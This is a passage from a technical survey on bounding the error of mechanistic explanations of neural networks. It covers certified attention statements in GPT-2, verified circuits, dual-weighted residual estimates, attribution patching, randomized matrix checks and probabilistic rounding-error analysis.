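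Zonotopes avoid both problems for linear operations. A zonotope describes each quantity as a fixed centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that each lie between −1 and 1. If $x = \alpha$, then $x - 0.5x$ simplifies to $0.5\alpha$. A rotated square is also a zonotope, with coordinates $(\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)/\sqrt2$, so it doesn't have to be enclosed in a larger box.

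Nonlinear functions still introduce error. On the interval from −1 to 1, a zonotope can represent ReLU as $0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25\beta$, where $\beta$ is a new unknown. This covers the true value at every point but adds an unknown for every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative. After several layers there are so many unknowns that the software has to merge some of them, which brings back wrapping.

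Linear relaxation, used in verifiers such as CROWN, bounds each nonlinear function above and below with straight lines. The verifier substitutes these lines backwards from output to input, so terms that depend on the same input can cancel. This works well for ReLU but less well for attention scores, which multiply two uncertain quantities, a query and a key.

### Certified statements about attention

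Zhang and colleagues designed their sets, called constrained polynomial zonotopes, for attention. These sets allow products of the shared unknowns, so they can represent the multiplication of queries and keys exactly. They also include constraints, such as requiring attention weights to sum to 1.

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows why it matters that the weights must sum to 1. Three weights lie in the intervals 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.2 to 0.4. The lower limits already add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token leads by 0.2. Without the constraint, the intervals would allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5.

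Without such constraints, a more elaborate set can give looser bounds than plain intervals. In one test on a two-layer synthetic transformer, the output bounds had an average width of 77 with intervals, 2,767 with unconstrained polynomial zonotopes and 9 with constrained ones. LayerNorm can make interval bounds even wider. In BERT-tiny, a language model with 4.4 million parameters, their width was about $10^{15}$ because the interval for the variance included values close to zero.

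Zhang and colleagues use these sets to certify statements about attention heads, mainly that a head's most-attended token stays the same when every coordinate of every token's embedding moves by up to $\epsilon$. At first they passed the sets through one layer at a time, and wrapping made the sets too loose to certify much in later blocks. On the four-block synthetic model with $\epsilon = 0.005$, they could certify only 12.5% of such statements in the third block and none in the fourth.

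They therefore replaced the layer-by-layer calculation with a single linear approximation of all the earlier layers together, computed from the network's derivatives at the chosen input. Certification rose to 95% in the third block and 85% in the fourth. As with multiplying out the matrices in Max-of-K, this works because cancellation between layers happens inside the combined derivative. The derivatives take a lot of computation. For eight tokens in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, they require 6,144 backward passes through the earlier layers at each point examined.

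These are the results for GPT-2 small with $\epsilon = 0.001$. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 2 is the third of twelve. The search column gives the percentage of statements for which random sampling and a gradient-guided search found no counterexample, so the percentage that are true can't be higher.

| Layer | Statements tested | Certified | Survived the search | Linear approximation error |
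|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 480 | 70.2% | 72.7% | None to bound |
| 1 | 480 | 47.9% | 78.1% | Estimated by sampling |
| 2 | 96 | 27.1% | 62.5% | Estimated by sampling |

Certification falls with depth, and its gap below the search's limit widens from 2.5 points at layer 0 to 30 at layer 1 and 35 at layer 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap at layer 1 to keeping only 128 of the 6,144 columns of derivatives and treating the rest as error.

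The last column matters because a linear approximation has some error, and a proof needs a bound on it. Layer 0 has no earlier layers to approximate, so its certificates use formulas alone. For deeper layers and the model's final output, Zhang and colleagues evaluate the network at a small number of nearby points, take the largest error they see and multiply it by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, two certificates for GPT-2's output turned out to be false, so they raised the factor to 2. The deeper results are careful estimates, because an unsampled point could still have a larger error.

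A rigorous alternative to the sampled estimate uses the product of Lipschitz constants. For the fourth block of the synthetic model with $\epsilon = 0.005$, this bound on the approximation error is 125, while the sampled estimate, including its safety factor, is 0.061. Part of the gap comes from a crude formula that bounds the approximation error by twice the largest possible change in the output. The rigorous bound also grows faster from block to block, by factors of 9.4 and then 11.6, exactly as the recursion predicts, while the sampled estimate grows by factors of about 3 and 5.

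A similar bound limits the results for GPT-2's next-token prediction. Comparing the top token with its 19 closest alternatives certifies 90% of predictions at $\epsilon = 0.002$. The other 50,237 tokens are too many to compare this way, so Zhang and colleagues multiply the length of each token's vector by the largest distance the final state might move. This lowers the share of certified predictions to 40%.

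Some of the reported certificates can't be right. For the fourth block of the synthetic model, the certification rate is 85%, but only 80% of statements survived the search, so at least 2 of the 40 certificates are false if both figures count the same statements. The discrepancy is much larger for statements that a given token keeps at least 20% of a head's attention. At layer 0 of GPT-2 with $\epsilon = 0.005$, the certified rate is 85.4%, but only 44.8% survived the search. Sampling can't explain this, because these certificates don't use the sampled estimate. Zhang and colleagues report no false certificates in 450 tests, but those tests concern the models' final outputs. The rates in the table don't have this contradiction, because they stay below the share that survived the search.

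The method can still distinguish heads that look alike on individual inputs. Earlier research identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer, 0.1 and 0.10, as attending to repeated names. On 60 test sentences with $\epsilon = 0.0005$, Zhang and colleagues certified head 0.10 every time but head 0.1 only once. An explanation that relies on both heads is therefore certified on only one sentence, because the claims about both heads must hold.

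### Finding circuits with a verifier

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* avoids the recursion in another way, by bounding the accumulated error directly. It joins the full network and a candidate circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to look for a proof that the two outputs differ by no more than a chosen tolerance anywhere in a region of inputs. The shared input matters because bounding each output separately and subtracting the bounds would run into the dependency problem, as with $x - x$.

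To find a circuit, the researchers start with the whole network and try removing one component at a time, setting it to zero. They keep a removal only if the verifier can still prove that the outputs stay close. As a comparison, they ran the same search but checked the outputs only on the three sample images used to build each circuit. They tested four vision networks, all very small:

| Task | Components | Sampled circuits that hold across the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, verified | Time, verified |
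|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 s |

The verified circuits hold across the region by construction. They are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, so in these cases a guarantee doesn't require a much more complicated explanation. Verification does take far more computation than the sampled search, which finishes in under a second. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, and GPT-2 small has about 12,000 times as many. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that exactly verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, and limits each query to 45 seconds.

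They also used the verifier to strengthen ablation tests. They required the circuit to work for every combination of values that the rest of the network takes on some input in the region, instead of setting the rest to zero or to its average. This resembles the worst-case ablation in a compact proof, but it excludes values that the network can't produce on inputs in that region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or average values passed this test.

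### One input, a small region or every input

The guarantees cover very different sets of inputs. The Max-of-K bounds of Gross and colleagues apply to every possible input. The crosscoder proof would cover a dataset and evaluate its error terms separately for each input. The certificates for GPT-2 cover a small region around one text, and a verified vision circuit covers small regions around three images from the same class.

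For language models, a small region around an input may contain no other text. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about $4\times10^{37}$ texts of eight tokens, and covering them all would take a separate certificate for each. Such a certificate shows that a head's behaviour is stable under small disturbances to one text, but the head may still behave differently in another sentence.

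Image regions contain other images, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* reports what happens as the regions grow. On handwritten digits, raising the radius from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average verified circuit from 15.8 to 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons. On the taxiing task, the average circuit at a radius of 0.01 kept 7.9 of the 8 filters, where the guarantee holds because the explanation omits almost nothing.

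Small regions make verification easier because the network is almost linear inside them. Most ReLU units stay on or stay off, LayerNorm divides by nearly the same number, and attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. The layer recursion could use these smaller local constants only if each region contains both the network's values and the explanation's, so the region must be at least as large as the explanation's accumulated error. Current crosscoders probably make errors much larger than the disturbances certified in GPT-2, so those certificates couldn't yet support a composed explanation, even for a single text.

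## A posteriori error estimates

An a priori bound uses general properties, such as norms and Lipschitz constants, and can be computed before running the approximation. An a posteriori bound uses the approximation obtained. The layer recursion mixes the two, because it measures each defect on the explanation's own values but multiplies it by Lipschitz constants that allow for an error in the worst direction. Those constants cause most of the bound's growth, so an obvious improvement is to replace them with the output's sensitivity to the explanation's actual errors.

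Engineers who simulate physical systems routinely use a posteriori error estimates. According to *A Posteriori Single- and Multi-Goal Error Control and Adaptivity* (2024), the estimates of the 1970s measured error over the whole solution with a single norm. But an engineer often wants one number, such as the drag on a cylinder in a flowing liquid, and an error far downstream may barely affect it. Goal-oriented methods therefore estimate the error in that number. For a neural network, the number could be the difference between the correct answer's score and the highest score among the other answers.

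### Weighting each defect by its effect on the output

Becker and Rannacher developed the dual-weighted residual method, a widely used goal-oriented method that estimates the error in a chosen number computed from an approximate solution. Rannacher's *Adaptive Finite Element Methods for Partial Differential Equations* describes the estimate as a sum of local errors, each multiplied by a weight. The local error is the amount by which the approximate solution fails to satisfy the equations at one place. The weight is the effect that a small error there has on the chosen number. Solving a second problem, called the dual or adjoint problem, gives all the weights at once.

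In a neural network, the defects are the local errors, and backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in training, solves the adjoint problem. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Run the explanation and record its values $b_l$ after each layer.
2. Give each real layer the explanation's values from the layer before, and subtract to get the defect with its sign and direction, $\mathbf d_l = f^l(b_{l-1}) - b_l$.
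3. Backpropagate from the chosen output $J$ to get its gradient $g_l$ with respect to the values after each layer.
4. Multiply each defect by its gradient and add the results, keeping the signs:

$$J(a_N) - J(b_N) \;\approx\; g_1\cdot\mathbf d_1 + g_2\cdot\mathbf d_2 + \cdots + g_N\cdot\mathbf d_N.$$

Suppose a network has one number per layer and multiplies its input by 2, then by 0.5, then by 3. For an input of 1, the layer values are 2, 1 and 3. An explanation gives 1.9, 1 and 2.8, so the accumulated error at the output is 0.2.

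| Layer | Real layer's output from the explanation's values | Explanation's value | Defect | Gradient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (× 2) | 2 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 2 (× 0.5) | 0.95 | 1 | −0.05 | 3 | −0.15 |
| 3 (× 3) | 3 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The contributions add up to 0.2, exactly the accumulated error. A bound that ignores the signs gives 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.5, an effectivity index of 2.5. The first layer's weight of 2 is not used because the first defect arises after multiplication by that weight.

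The signs also matter when improving the explanation. Removing the defect at layer 2 would raise the accumulated error from 0.2 to 0.35, because that defect was cancelling the one at layer 1. *A Posteriori Error Analysis and Uncertainty Quantification* (Estep and Holst, 2014) lists the same difficulty in physical simulation, where cancellation between errors makes it hard to decide which part of a mesh to refine.

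Physicists use these estimates because they don't have the exact solution. But running a network on the input gives its exact output, and step 2 already takes about that much computation. The estimate is therefore a poor way to find the accumulated error on one input, but it does show how much each layer contributes. *Interactions between crosscoder features* defines its defects on the explanation's own values, so someone could weight them this way, one text at a time, without a Lipschitz constant for attention.

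Two recent papers use such estimates to adapt a network's architecture. *An optimal control approach for neural network architecture adaptation* (2026) estimates an error for each layer of a trained network, inserts a new layer where the error is largest, and trains again. *Layerwise goal-oriented adaptivity for neural ODEs* (2026) derives a dual-weighted estimate for choosing layers in a similar way. Both treat the network as a coarse version of an ideal network with continuous depth, so their estimates measure the network's distance from that ideal. An explanation's error is instead its distance from the network.

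### Errors passed between components

Many physical simulations consist of separately solved components, so they are more like a composed explanation. Tavener, Carey and colleagues point out in *Estimating and controlling "communication" errors in multiphysics problems* that when components exchange information, they also pass on the errors in it.

Estep and Holst describe a simulation of heat flowing between a fluid and a solid, with a separate calculation for each. The overall accuracy depended on how accurately the two calculations exchanged the temperature gradient at their shared boundary. Refining both meshes improved the results less than it should have until the researchers computed the heat flow across the boundary more carefully.

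*Adaptive Finite Element Solution of Multiscale PDE-ODE Systems* (Johansson, Chaudhry, Estep and colleagues, 2014) estimates the error in a simulation of the heart's electrical activity. One equation describes the tissue, and a separate set of equations describes the chemistry inside each of up to ten billion cells. The method solves the cell equations for a random sample of cells and passes averages to the tissue equation. The error estimate has separate terms for the tissue calculation, the cell calculation, the transfer between them and the sampling, so it shows which one to improve.

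An explanation has a transfer error of this kind if it describes neighbouring layers with separately trained lists of features and has to translate from one list to the next. A dual-weighted estimate could treat the translation as an extra layer with its own defect.

The weights can be much less accurate than the solution, because a weight that is 10% off changes its defect's contribution by only 10%. Estep and Holst therefore include a method that solves the adjoint problem on a coarse mesh. The counterpart for a network would be to backpropagate through the simpler explanation instead of the real layers.

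### What the gradient leaves out

The estimate is exact for linear layers because their gradients are the same everywhere. With nonlinear layers, the gradient changes between the explanation's values and the network's values. Suppose the explanation has a value of 1 where the real layer gives 1.1, and the next layer squares it. The true error is $1.21 - 1 = 0.21$. The gradient of $x^2$ at 1 is 2, so the estimate is $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$. The missing 0.01 is the square of the defect.

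The general case has the same form. Let $F_l$ be the chosen output as a function of the values after layer $l$, with all later layers real. Then

$$J(a_N) - J(b_N) = \sum_{l=1}^{N}\big[F_l(b_l + \mathbf d_l) - F_l(b_l)\big].$$

This is exact, because $F_l(b_l + \mathbf d_l)$ equals $F_{l-1}(b_{l-1})$, so neighbouring terms cancel and only the two ends remain. Replacing each bracket with a gradient times a defect leaves an error of at most $\tfrac12 M_l\|\mathbf d_l\|^2$ per layer, where $M_l$ bounds the second derivatives of $F_l$ between the two points. Computing every gradient this way takes a separate backward pass for each layer. A single pass that uses the explanation's values throughout takes less computation but adds errors involving products of defects from different layers.

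Halving every defect cuts this second-order error to a quarter but only halves the bound from the layer recursion. The difficulty is $M_l$, which depends on every layer after $l$. Bounding it from the properties of separate layers requires multiplying constants again.

Estep and Holst also give an exact formula for nonlinear problems, which uses an average of the derivative between the true and approximate solutions. In the squaring example that average is 2.1, and $2.1 \times 0.1$ is exactly 0.21. But finding the average requires the true solution, so in practice they substitute the approximate solution. Rannacher combines the error in the original problem with the error in the adjoint problem. The remaining term grows only with the cube of the errors, and he neglects it.

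The estimates can still be very good. In Rannacher's drag calculation, the true error fell from 1.5% to 0.1% as the mesh improved, and the estimate was always between 1.3 and 2.1 times the true error. But proofs of reliability need further assumptions. *Reliability and efficiency of DWR-type a posteriori error estimates* (2020) cites two-sided bounds that assume saturation, which roughly means that a richer approximation would reduce the error by a fixed factor.

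The gradient is badly misleading for some functions in networks. If the explanation's input to a ReLU is −0.1, the gradient there is 0, so a defect of 1 contributes nothing to the estimate, even though the real output rises from 0 to 0.9.

Attention causes a similar failure. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and the first scores 10 points higher. Its attention weight is 0.99995, and the gradient of that weight is about 0.000045 per point. If an error lowers that difference by 20 points, nearly all the attention moves to the other token, but the gradient predicts a change of only 0.0009. *AtP* (2024) identifies this as a common reason for gradient methods to miss important components. Its method recomputes the softmax exactly when queries or keys change, and uses gradients only for the layers after that.

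### Gradient estimates in language models

Interpretability researchers have tested gradient estimates extensively through attribution patching, which approximates activation patching. Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one prompt with its activity on a contrasting prompt and measures the change in the output, which requires a new run for every component. Attribution patching estimates the output changes for all components from one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each component's activity by the gradient, as the dual-weighted estimate does with defects.

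Gradient estimates can match the measured effects poorly. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the two on connections between components and found that they shared only 27% of their variation. The gradient estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the missing terms. For a component whose activity changes by $\delta$, they write the true effect on the output $M$ as

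$$\nabla M\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta + \Phi, \qquad |\Phi| \le \tfrac16 L_3\|\delta\|^3,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $L_3$ bounds how fast it changes along the way. The middle term takes only one more backward pass, which brings the total to about three times the computation of a single pass. Splitting the change into $K$ steps and correcting each one divides the bound on $\Phi$ by $K^2$. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

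Zhang and Wang also tried to turn the formula into a bound by estimating $L_3$ from the second derivatives at three points between the old and new activity. The bound held in 82% of cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. In GPT-2 it was typically 3.4 times too large but still sometimes failed, because three points can miss the place where the derivatives change fastest.

Estimating the second-order term from each component alone fails because the term also depends on the rest of the network. For MLP neurons, the second derivative through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than leaving them uncorrected.

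These experiments change one component at a time, but a composed explanation changes many at once, which adds a second-order term for every pair of components, or 4,950 terms for 100 components. Zhang and Wang leave those terms out because they don't affect the ranking of individual components.

Errors in the gradient estimates may not cancel when the estimates are added up. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that, on a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign. If 1,000 estimates are each 0.001 too low, their sum is too low by 1. The shared sign also makes the errors easier to correct. They measured a small sample of components exactly and shifted all the other estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same running time on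 exact measurements of the components with the largest estimates.

Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. For effects averaged over many factual prompts, a correction learned separately for each component removed 75% to 79% of the error. But Zhang, Zheng and Wang note that accurate estimates for separate components don't show that a whole circuit is faithful when all its components change together.

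*AtP* moves from estimates towards bounds. It uses gradients to pick out the components with large effects, then exactly patches random subsets of the rest. If the gradients had missed a large effect, patching those subsets would probably reveal it, so the results give a statistical limit on the size of the missed effects.

### Random checks on matrix products

For products of matrices, random checks can give bounds with a precise probability of failure. The simplest, Freivalds' test from the 1970s, checks whether $AB = C$ without multiplying $A$ by $B$. It picks a vector $x$ of random zeros and ones, computes $A(Bx)$ and $Cx$, and compares them. If $AB = C$, the two results always agree.

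If $AB \neq C$, some row of $AB - C$ has a nonzero entry. Whatever the other entries of $x$ are, at most one of the two choices for the matching entry makes the product of that row with $x$ zero. Each test therefore detects the error with probability at least one half, and 20 independent tests all miss it with probability less than one in a million. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, 20 tests take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for ordinary matrix multiplication.

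This could shorten a proof about Max-of-K, although Gross and colleagues don't use it. Their bound of 5.67 on the row difference takes $vd^2$ operations because the proof has to multiply out two groups of matrices. If the proof includes those products, the checker can test them with about $vd$ operations per random vector and apply the row-difference inequality with another $vd$. The best bound Gross and colleagues found at that order of computation was 97. In the toy model, 20 tests take more multiplications than computing the products directly, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 1,000, they take about a twenty-fifth as many.

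Freivalds' test requires the supplied product to be exact, and a rounded product would fail. A more flexible check bounds the size of a matrix instead of testing whether it is zero. Halko, Martinsson and Tropp (2009), in *Finding structure with randomness*, use one to measure what a low-rank approximation leaves out. Draw $r$ random vectors $\omega^{(1)},\dots,\omega^{(r)}$ whose entries are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. For any fixed matrix $B$ and any $\alpha > 1$,

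$$\|B\| \;\le\; \alpha\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\max_{i}\,\big\|B\,\omega^{(i)}\big\|,$$

except with probability at most $\alpha^{-r}$. The bound can fail only if every random vector happens to be nearly perpendicular to the direction that $B$ stretches most, and each one does so with a probability of at most $1/\alpha$.

With $\alpha = 10$ and six vectors, the failure probability is one in a million. If $B$ is a product, the checker multiplies each vector by one factor at a time without forming the product. Terms with opposing signs or directions therefore cancel as they do in the true product.

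The bound can still be loose. A random vector multiplied by $B$ typically has a length close to the Frobenius norm of $B$. The Max-of-K remainder $R$ has a Frobenius norm of about 12, so $\alpha = 10$ gives a bound of around 100 or more, while the spectral norm is 7.6. Using $\alpha = 2$ with 20 vectors lowers the bound to perhaps 30 and keeps the failure probability below one in a million. Halko, Martinsson and Tropp call the estimate "somewhat crude". They recommend multiplying repeatedly by the matrix and its transpose, which turns a random vector towards the direction the matrix stretches most.

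The probability in both checks comes from the random vectors that the checker draws. Neither check assumes that the matrix or the network's inputs are random. A failure probability of one in a million means that, for any given matrix, at most one run in a million would accept a false claim. In all the other runs, the bound holds for every vector the matrix could receive, including one that an adversary chose. Testing a model on random inputs doesn't give this protection. The checker has to draw the random vectors after the matrices are fixed, because someone who knew the vectors in advance could construct a false product that passes.

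### Row norms of the Max-of-4 remainder

A deterministic calculation can also account for cancellation between all four remainders without writing out their 64 × 64 product. The calculation below is new except for its starting norms, which come from Gross and colleagues.

Let $A = E_q^{\perp}Q^{\perp}(K^{\perp})^{\mathsf T}$ and $B = E_k^{\perp}$, so that $R = AB^{\mathsf T}$. Both $A$ and $B$ have 64 rows and 32 columns. The squared length of row $r$ of $R$ is

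$$\|R_r\|^2 = A_r\,(B^{\mathsf T}B)\,A_r^{\mathsf T}.$$

The matrix $B^{\mathsf T}B$, called a Gram matrix, is only 32 × 32 and holds the dot products between the columns of $B$. The row lengths depend on $B$ only through these dot products. Computing $A$, the Gram matrix and then all 64 row lengths takes on the order of $vd^2$ operations. The lengths are exact, apart from rounding.

The gap between two entries of a row is at most $\sqrt2$ times the row's length, so the length of the longest row gives a bound on the row difference. Gross and colleagues don't report the row lengths for seed 123, but their norms limit how long the longest row can be. The Frobenius norm of $R$ is about 12, so if all 64 rows were equally long, each would have length $12/\sqrt{64} = 1.5$. The longest row is therefore at least that long, and no row can be longer than the spectral norm, 7.6. This puts the bound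 between about 2.1 and 10.7, while the true row difference is 1.85.

The best published figure at the same order of computation is 5.67, or 7.94 for the same remainder as in this calculation. The row-length bound improves on 5.67 if the longest row is shorter than about 4, which is 2.7 times the typical length of 1.5. The longest row is unlikely to reach 7.6, the upper end of the range. No entry of $R$ is much larger than 1, so almost all 64 entries in such a row would have to be close to the maximum, but the matrix looks like noise. Anyone with the model's weights could compute the length of the longest row almost instantly.

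Random vectors can estimate the row lengths with fewer operations in a large model. If $\omega$ has independent standard normal entries, then entry $r$ of $R\omega$ is also normally distributed, and its standard deviation is the length of row $r$. Each random vector therefore gives one sample for every row and takes about $2vd + 2d^2$ multiplications.

This saves no computation in the toy model. The Gram calculation, 38 random vectors, and multiplying out $R$ in full each take about 230,000 multiplications. With 38 vectors, the estimated lengths need a safety factor of about 2.4 to keep the chance of underestimating any row's length below one in a million.

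| Method | Bound on row difference, seed 123 | Order of computation | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row-difference inequality, used once | 5.67 | $vd^2$ | Certain |
| Exact row lengths | Between 2.1 and 10.7 | $vd^2$ | Certain |
| Row lengths from 38 random vectors | Roughly 5 to 26 | $vd$ per vector | Fails at most once in a million runs |
| Row-difference inequality, used repeatedly | 97.06 | $vd$ | Certain |

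With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 1,000, multiplying out $R$ would take about 2.5 trillion multiplications, and the Gram calculation would take about 150 billion. Using 200 random vectors would take about 20 billion, with a safety factor of only 1.5.

Exact row lengths could raise the accuracy bound only slightly, because low-rank attention proofs that allow some multiplication already lose less than 3 percentage points on average. The random version could matter more, because replacing the bound of 97 with one of 26 or less would reduce the gap at which the larger token is sure to get more attention from about 14 steps to 4 or fewer. The random version also counts against the first premise of the pessimistic argument, that a short proof can use only separate summaries of the remainders, at least for readers who accept a proof with a tiny chance of error. The whole proof would not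 yet be shorter, because the OV circuit still takes $v^2d$ operations.

### From one input to every input

The matrix checks cover every input because the same four matrices apply to every pair of tokens. This coverage ends at the first nonlinear function, because an MLP acts as a different matrix for each pattern of active ReLU units.

A dual-weighted estimate has this problem from the start, because its gradients and defects both depend on the input. Suppose the three contributions in the earlier example are 0.15, −0.15 and 0.2 on half of all inputs, and −0.15, 0.15 and 0.2 on the other half. The accumulated error is 0.2 on every input. If we treat all inputs as one group and use only the range of each contribution, we have to allow for 0.15, 0.15 and 0.2 occurring together, so the bound is again 0.5, the same as without the signs.

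Splitting the inputs into the two halves restores the exact answer, but someone has to find the split and prove that the signs are constant within each half. If the signs change often, the number of groups grows until the proof is barely shorter than one that runs the model on every input.

The structure of some networks makes grouping easier. The cubic proof for Max-of-K can skip inputs with more than three distinct tokens because attention produces a weighted average. If the model is right whenever a single third token receives all the attention not given to the largest and last tokens, it is also right when several such tokens share that attention. The sub-cubic proofs group more coarsely, using one worst-case value for all third tokens sufficiently far below the largest, which contributes to their weaker bound.

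## Treating the unexplained remainder as random

A worst-case proof has to allow for errors that all reinforce one another, but errors with unrelated signs mostly cancel. In the earlier chain of a hundred multiplications, each off by 1%, the provable error was 170%. If each error's sign is random, the typical error is about 10%, because a sum of $n$ random signs typically has size $\sqrt n$. This estimate takes very little computation, but it assumes that the signs are unrelated.

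### The square-root rule for rounding errors

Wilkinson used the square root as a rule of thumb for rounding errors in the 1960s. Higham and Mary gave the first rigorous version for a wide class of algorithms. They assume that the relative rounding errors $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$ are independent, average zero and never exceed the unit roundoff $u$ in size. For any safety factor $\lambda > 0$,

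$$\Big|\prod_{i=1}^n (1+\delta_i) - 1\Big| \;\le\; \exp\Big(\lambda\sqrt n\,u + \frac{nu^2}{1-u}\Big) - 1$$

with probability at least $1 - 2\exp(-\lambda^2(1-u)^2/2)$. When $\sqrt n\,u$ is small, the right-hand side is about $\lambda\sqrt n\,u$, whereas the worst-case bound is about $nu$.

The proof takes the logarithm of the product, which turns it into a sum of $n$ independent terms. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent, bounded random variables is likely to stray from its average. Undoing the logarithm gives the bound.

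For a dot product with $n = 10{,}000$ terms, the bounds on the relative backward error are:

| Precision | $u$ | Worst case | $\lambda = 6$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half (16-bit) | $4.9\times10^{-4}$ | No bound | 0.34 | 0.053 |
| Single (32-bit) | $6.0\times10^{-8}$ | $6.0\times10^{-4}$ | $3.6\times10^{-5}$ | $6.0\times10^{-6}$ |
| Double (64-bit) | $1.1\times10^{-16}$ | $1.1\times10^{-12}$ | $6.7\times10^{-14}$ | $1.1\times10^{-14}$ |

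With $\lambda = 6$, the bound holds for all 10,000 terms at once with probability at least 99.97%. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for $\lambda = 1$, but the bound nearly always holds with that value in practice. In 5,000 single-precision dot products of vectors with random entries between 0 and 1, Higham and Mary found one exception, which needed $\lambda = 1.02$. They also factorized 1,139 matrices from real applications, and the bound with $\lambda = 1$ failed for two of them.

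The errors in those dot products did grow like $\sqrt n$, so no better bound is possible without further assumptions. When the entries ranged from −1 to 1 instead, the errors hardly grew. Higham and Mary, in *Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels*, later proved much smaller bounds for random data whose average is zero or close to it.

### Errors that share a sign

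The rule fails when errors tend to have the same sign. Suppose a computer adds up 10,000 ones in half precision, which can represent every whole number up to 2,048 but only even numbers above that. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which rounds back to 2,048, so the total never grows again. The final answer is 2,048 instead of 10,000, an error of about 80%. Numerical analysts call this stagnation. Higham and Mary observed it in single precision with random numbers between 0 and 1, where the error began to outgrow the probabilistic bound after about a million terms. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help, because stagnation makes the error grow faster than $\sqrt n$.

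Dependent errors cause a similar failure. If every term in a sum is the same, each addition makes the same rounding error until the total passes the next power of two, so the accumulated error grows like $n$ over long stretches.

*Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Bhola and Duraisamy, 2024) includes bias in the bound by replacing the exponent with $t + n|\mu|$, where $\mu$ is the average of $\log(1+\delta)$ and $t$ grows roughly like $\sqrt n$. Even a small bias eventually exceeds the random part because it grows in proportion to $n$. If errors average a tenth of the unit roundoff $u$, the bias contributes $1{,}000u$ after $n = 10{,}000$ operations, while the random part is typically no more than $100u$.

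Truncating a matrix introduces a bias of this kind. The truncated SVD of $A$ turns an input $x$ into a projection of $Ax$, so truncation can shorten the output but never lengthen it. If each of 100 components loses 1% of the length and nothing compensates, the final output has 37% of the right length. Random errors of the same size would typically change the length by 10%.

### Rounding at random

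Stochastic rounding is designed to make errors average zero. It rounds a number up or down at random, with the nearer value proportionally more likely. In half precision, 2,049 becomes 2,048 or 2,050 with equal probability, while 4,097 becomes 4,096 three times out of four and 4,100 otherwise. Adding 10,000 ones this way gives exactly 10,000 on average, with a typical error of about 160, or 1.6%.

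Connolly, Higham and Mary, in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis*, prove that the square-root rule always holds for stochastic rounding. Their proof relies on each error averaging zero, whatever the earlier errors were. This is a weaker property than independence, which fails because one error changes the numbers that the next operation rounds. The maximum error per operation doubles to $2u$, because a number can round to its farther neighbour.

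They also show that the computed answer is correct on average for sums, dot products and matrix products. This doesn't extend to methods that divide by a computed number, because the average of $1/x$ generally differs from 1 divided by the average of $x$.

An explanation could use the same idea by choosing its approximations at random. The earlier matrices with diagonals $(1, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 1)$ have best rank-one approximations that multiply to zero. We could instead approximate each matrix by keeping its larger diagonal entry with probability 10/11 or its smaller one with probability 1/11, and setting the kept entry to 1.1. Each random matrix has rank one and equals the original on average. If the two choices are independent, the average of their product equals the true product, which has diagonal $(0.1, 0.1)$.

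However, any single draw is a poor explanation. The product is zero 83% of the time and otherwise has a single entry of 1.21. Estimating the true entries to within about 10% requires averaging about 1,100 draws. Stochastic rounding avoids this problem because each random choice changes a number by only a tiny fraction. An explanation discards much more, so it needs many draws, and an average of a thousand random explanations is no longer a simple account of the network.

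Nonlinear layers also introduce bias. Suppose the true input to a ReLU is −0.1, and a random approximation gives −1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The input is right on average, but the average output is 0.45 instead of 0.

A researcher could instead replace the network's unexplained remainders with random numbers and check that it still works. The remainders would then be independent by construction, but any guarantee would apply only to the altered network.

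### Presuming independence until someone finds a correlation

Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a more general way to reason about unexplained structure in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). The average of a product of two quantities is

$$\mathbb E[XY] = \mathbb E[X]\,\mathbb E[Y] + \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y),$$

where the covariance measures how far the two vary together. A worst-case proof has to allow for the most harmful covariance possible. Christiano, Neyman and Xu instead start by assuming that it is zero, and revise the estimate if someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

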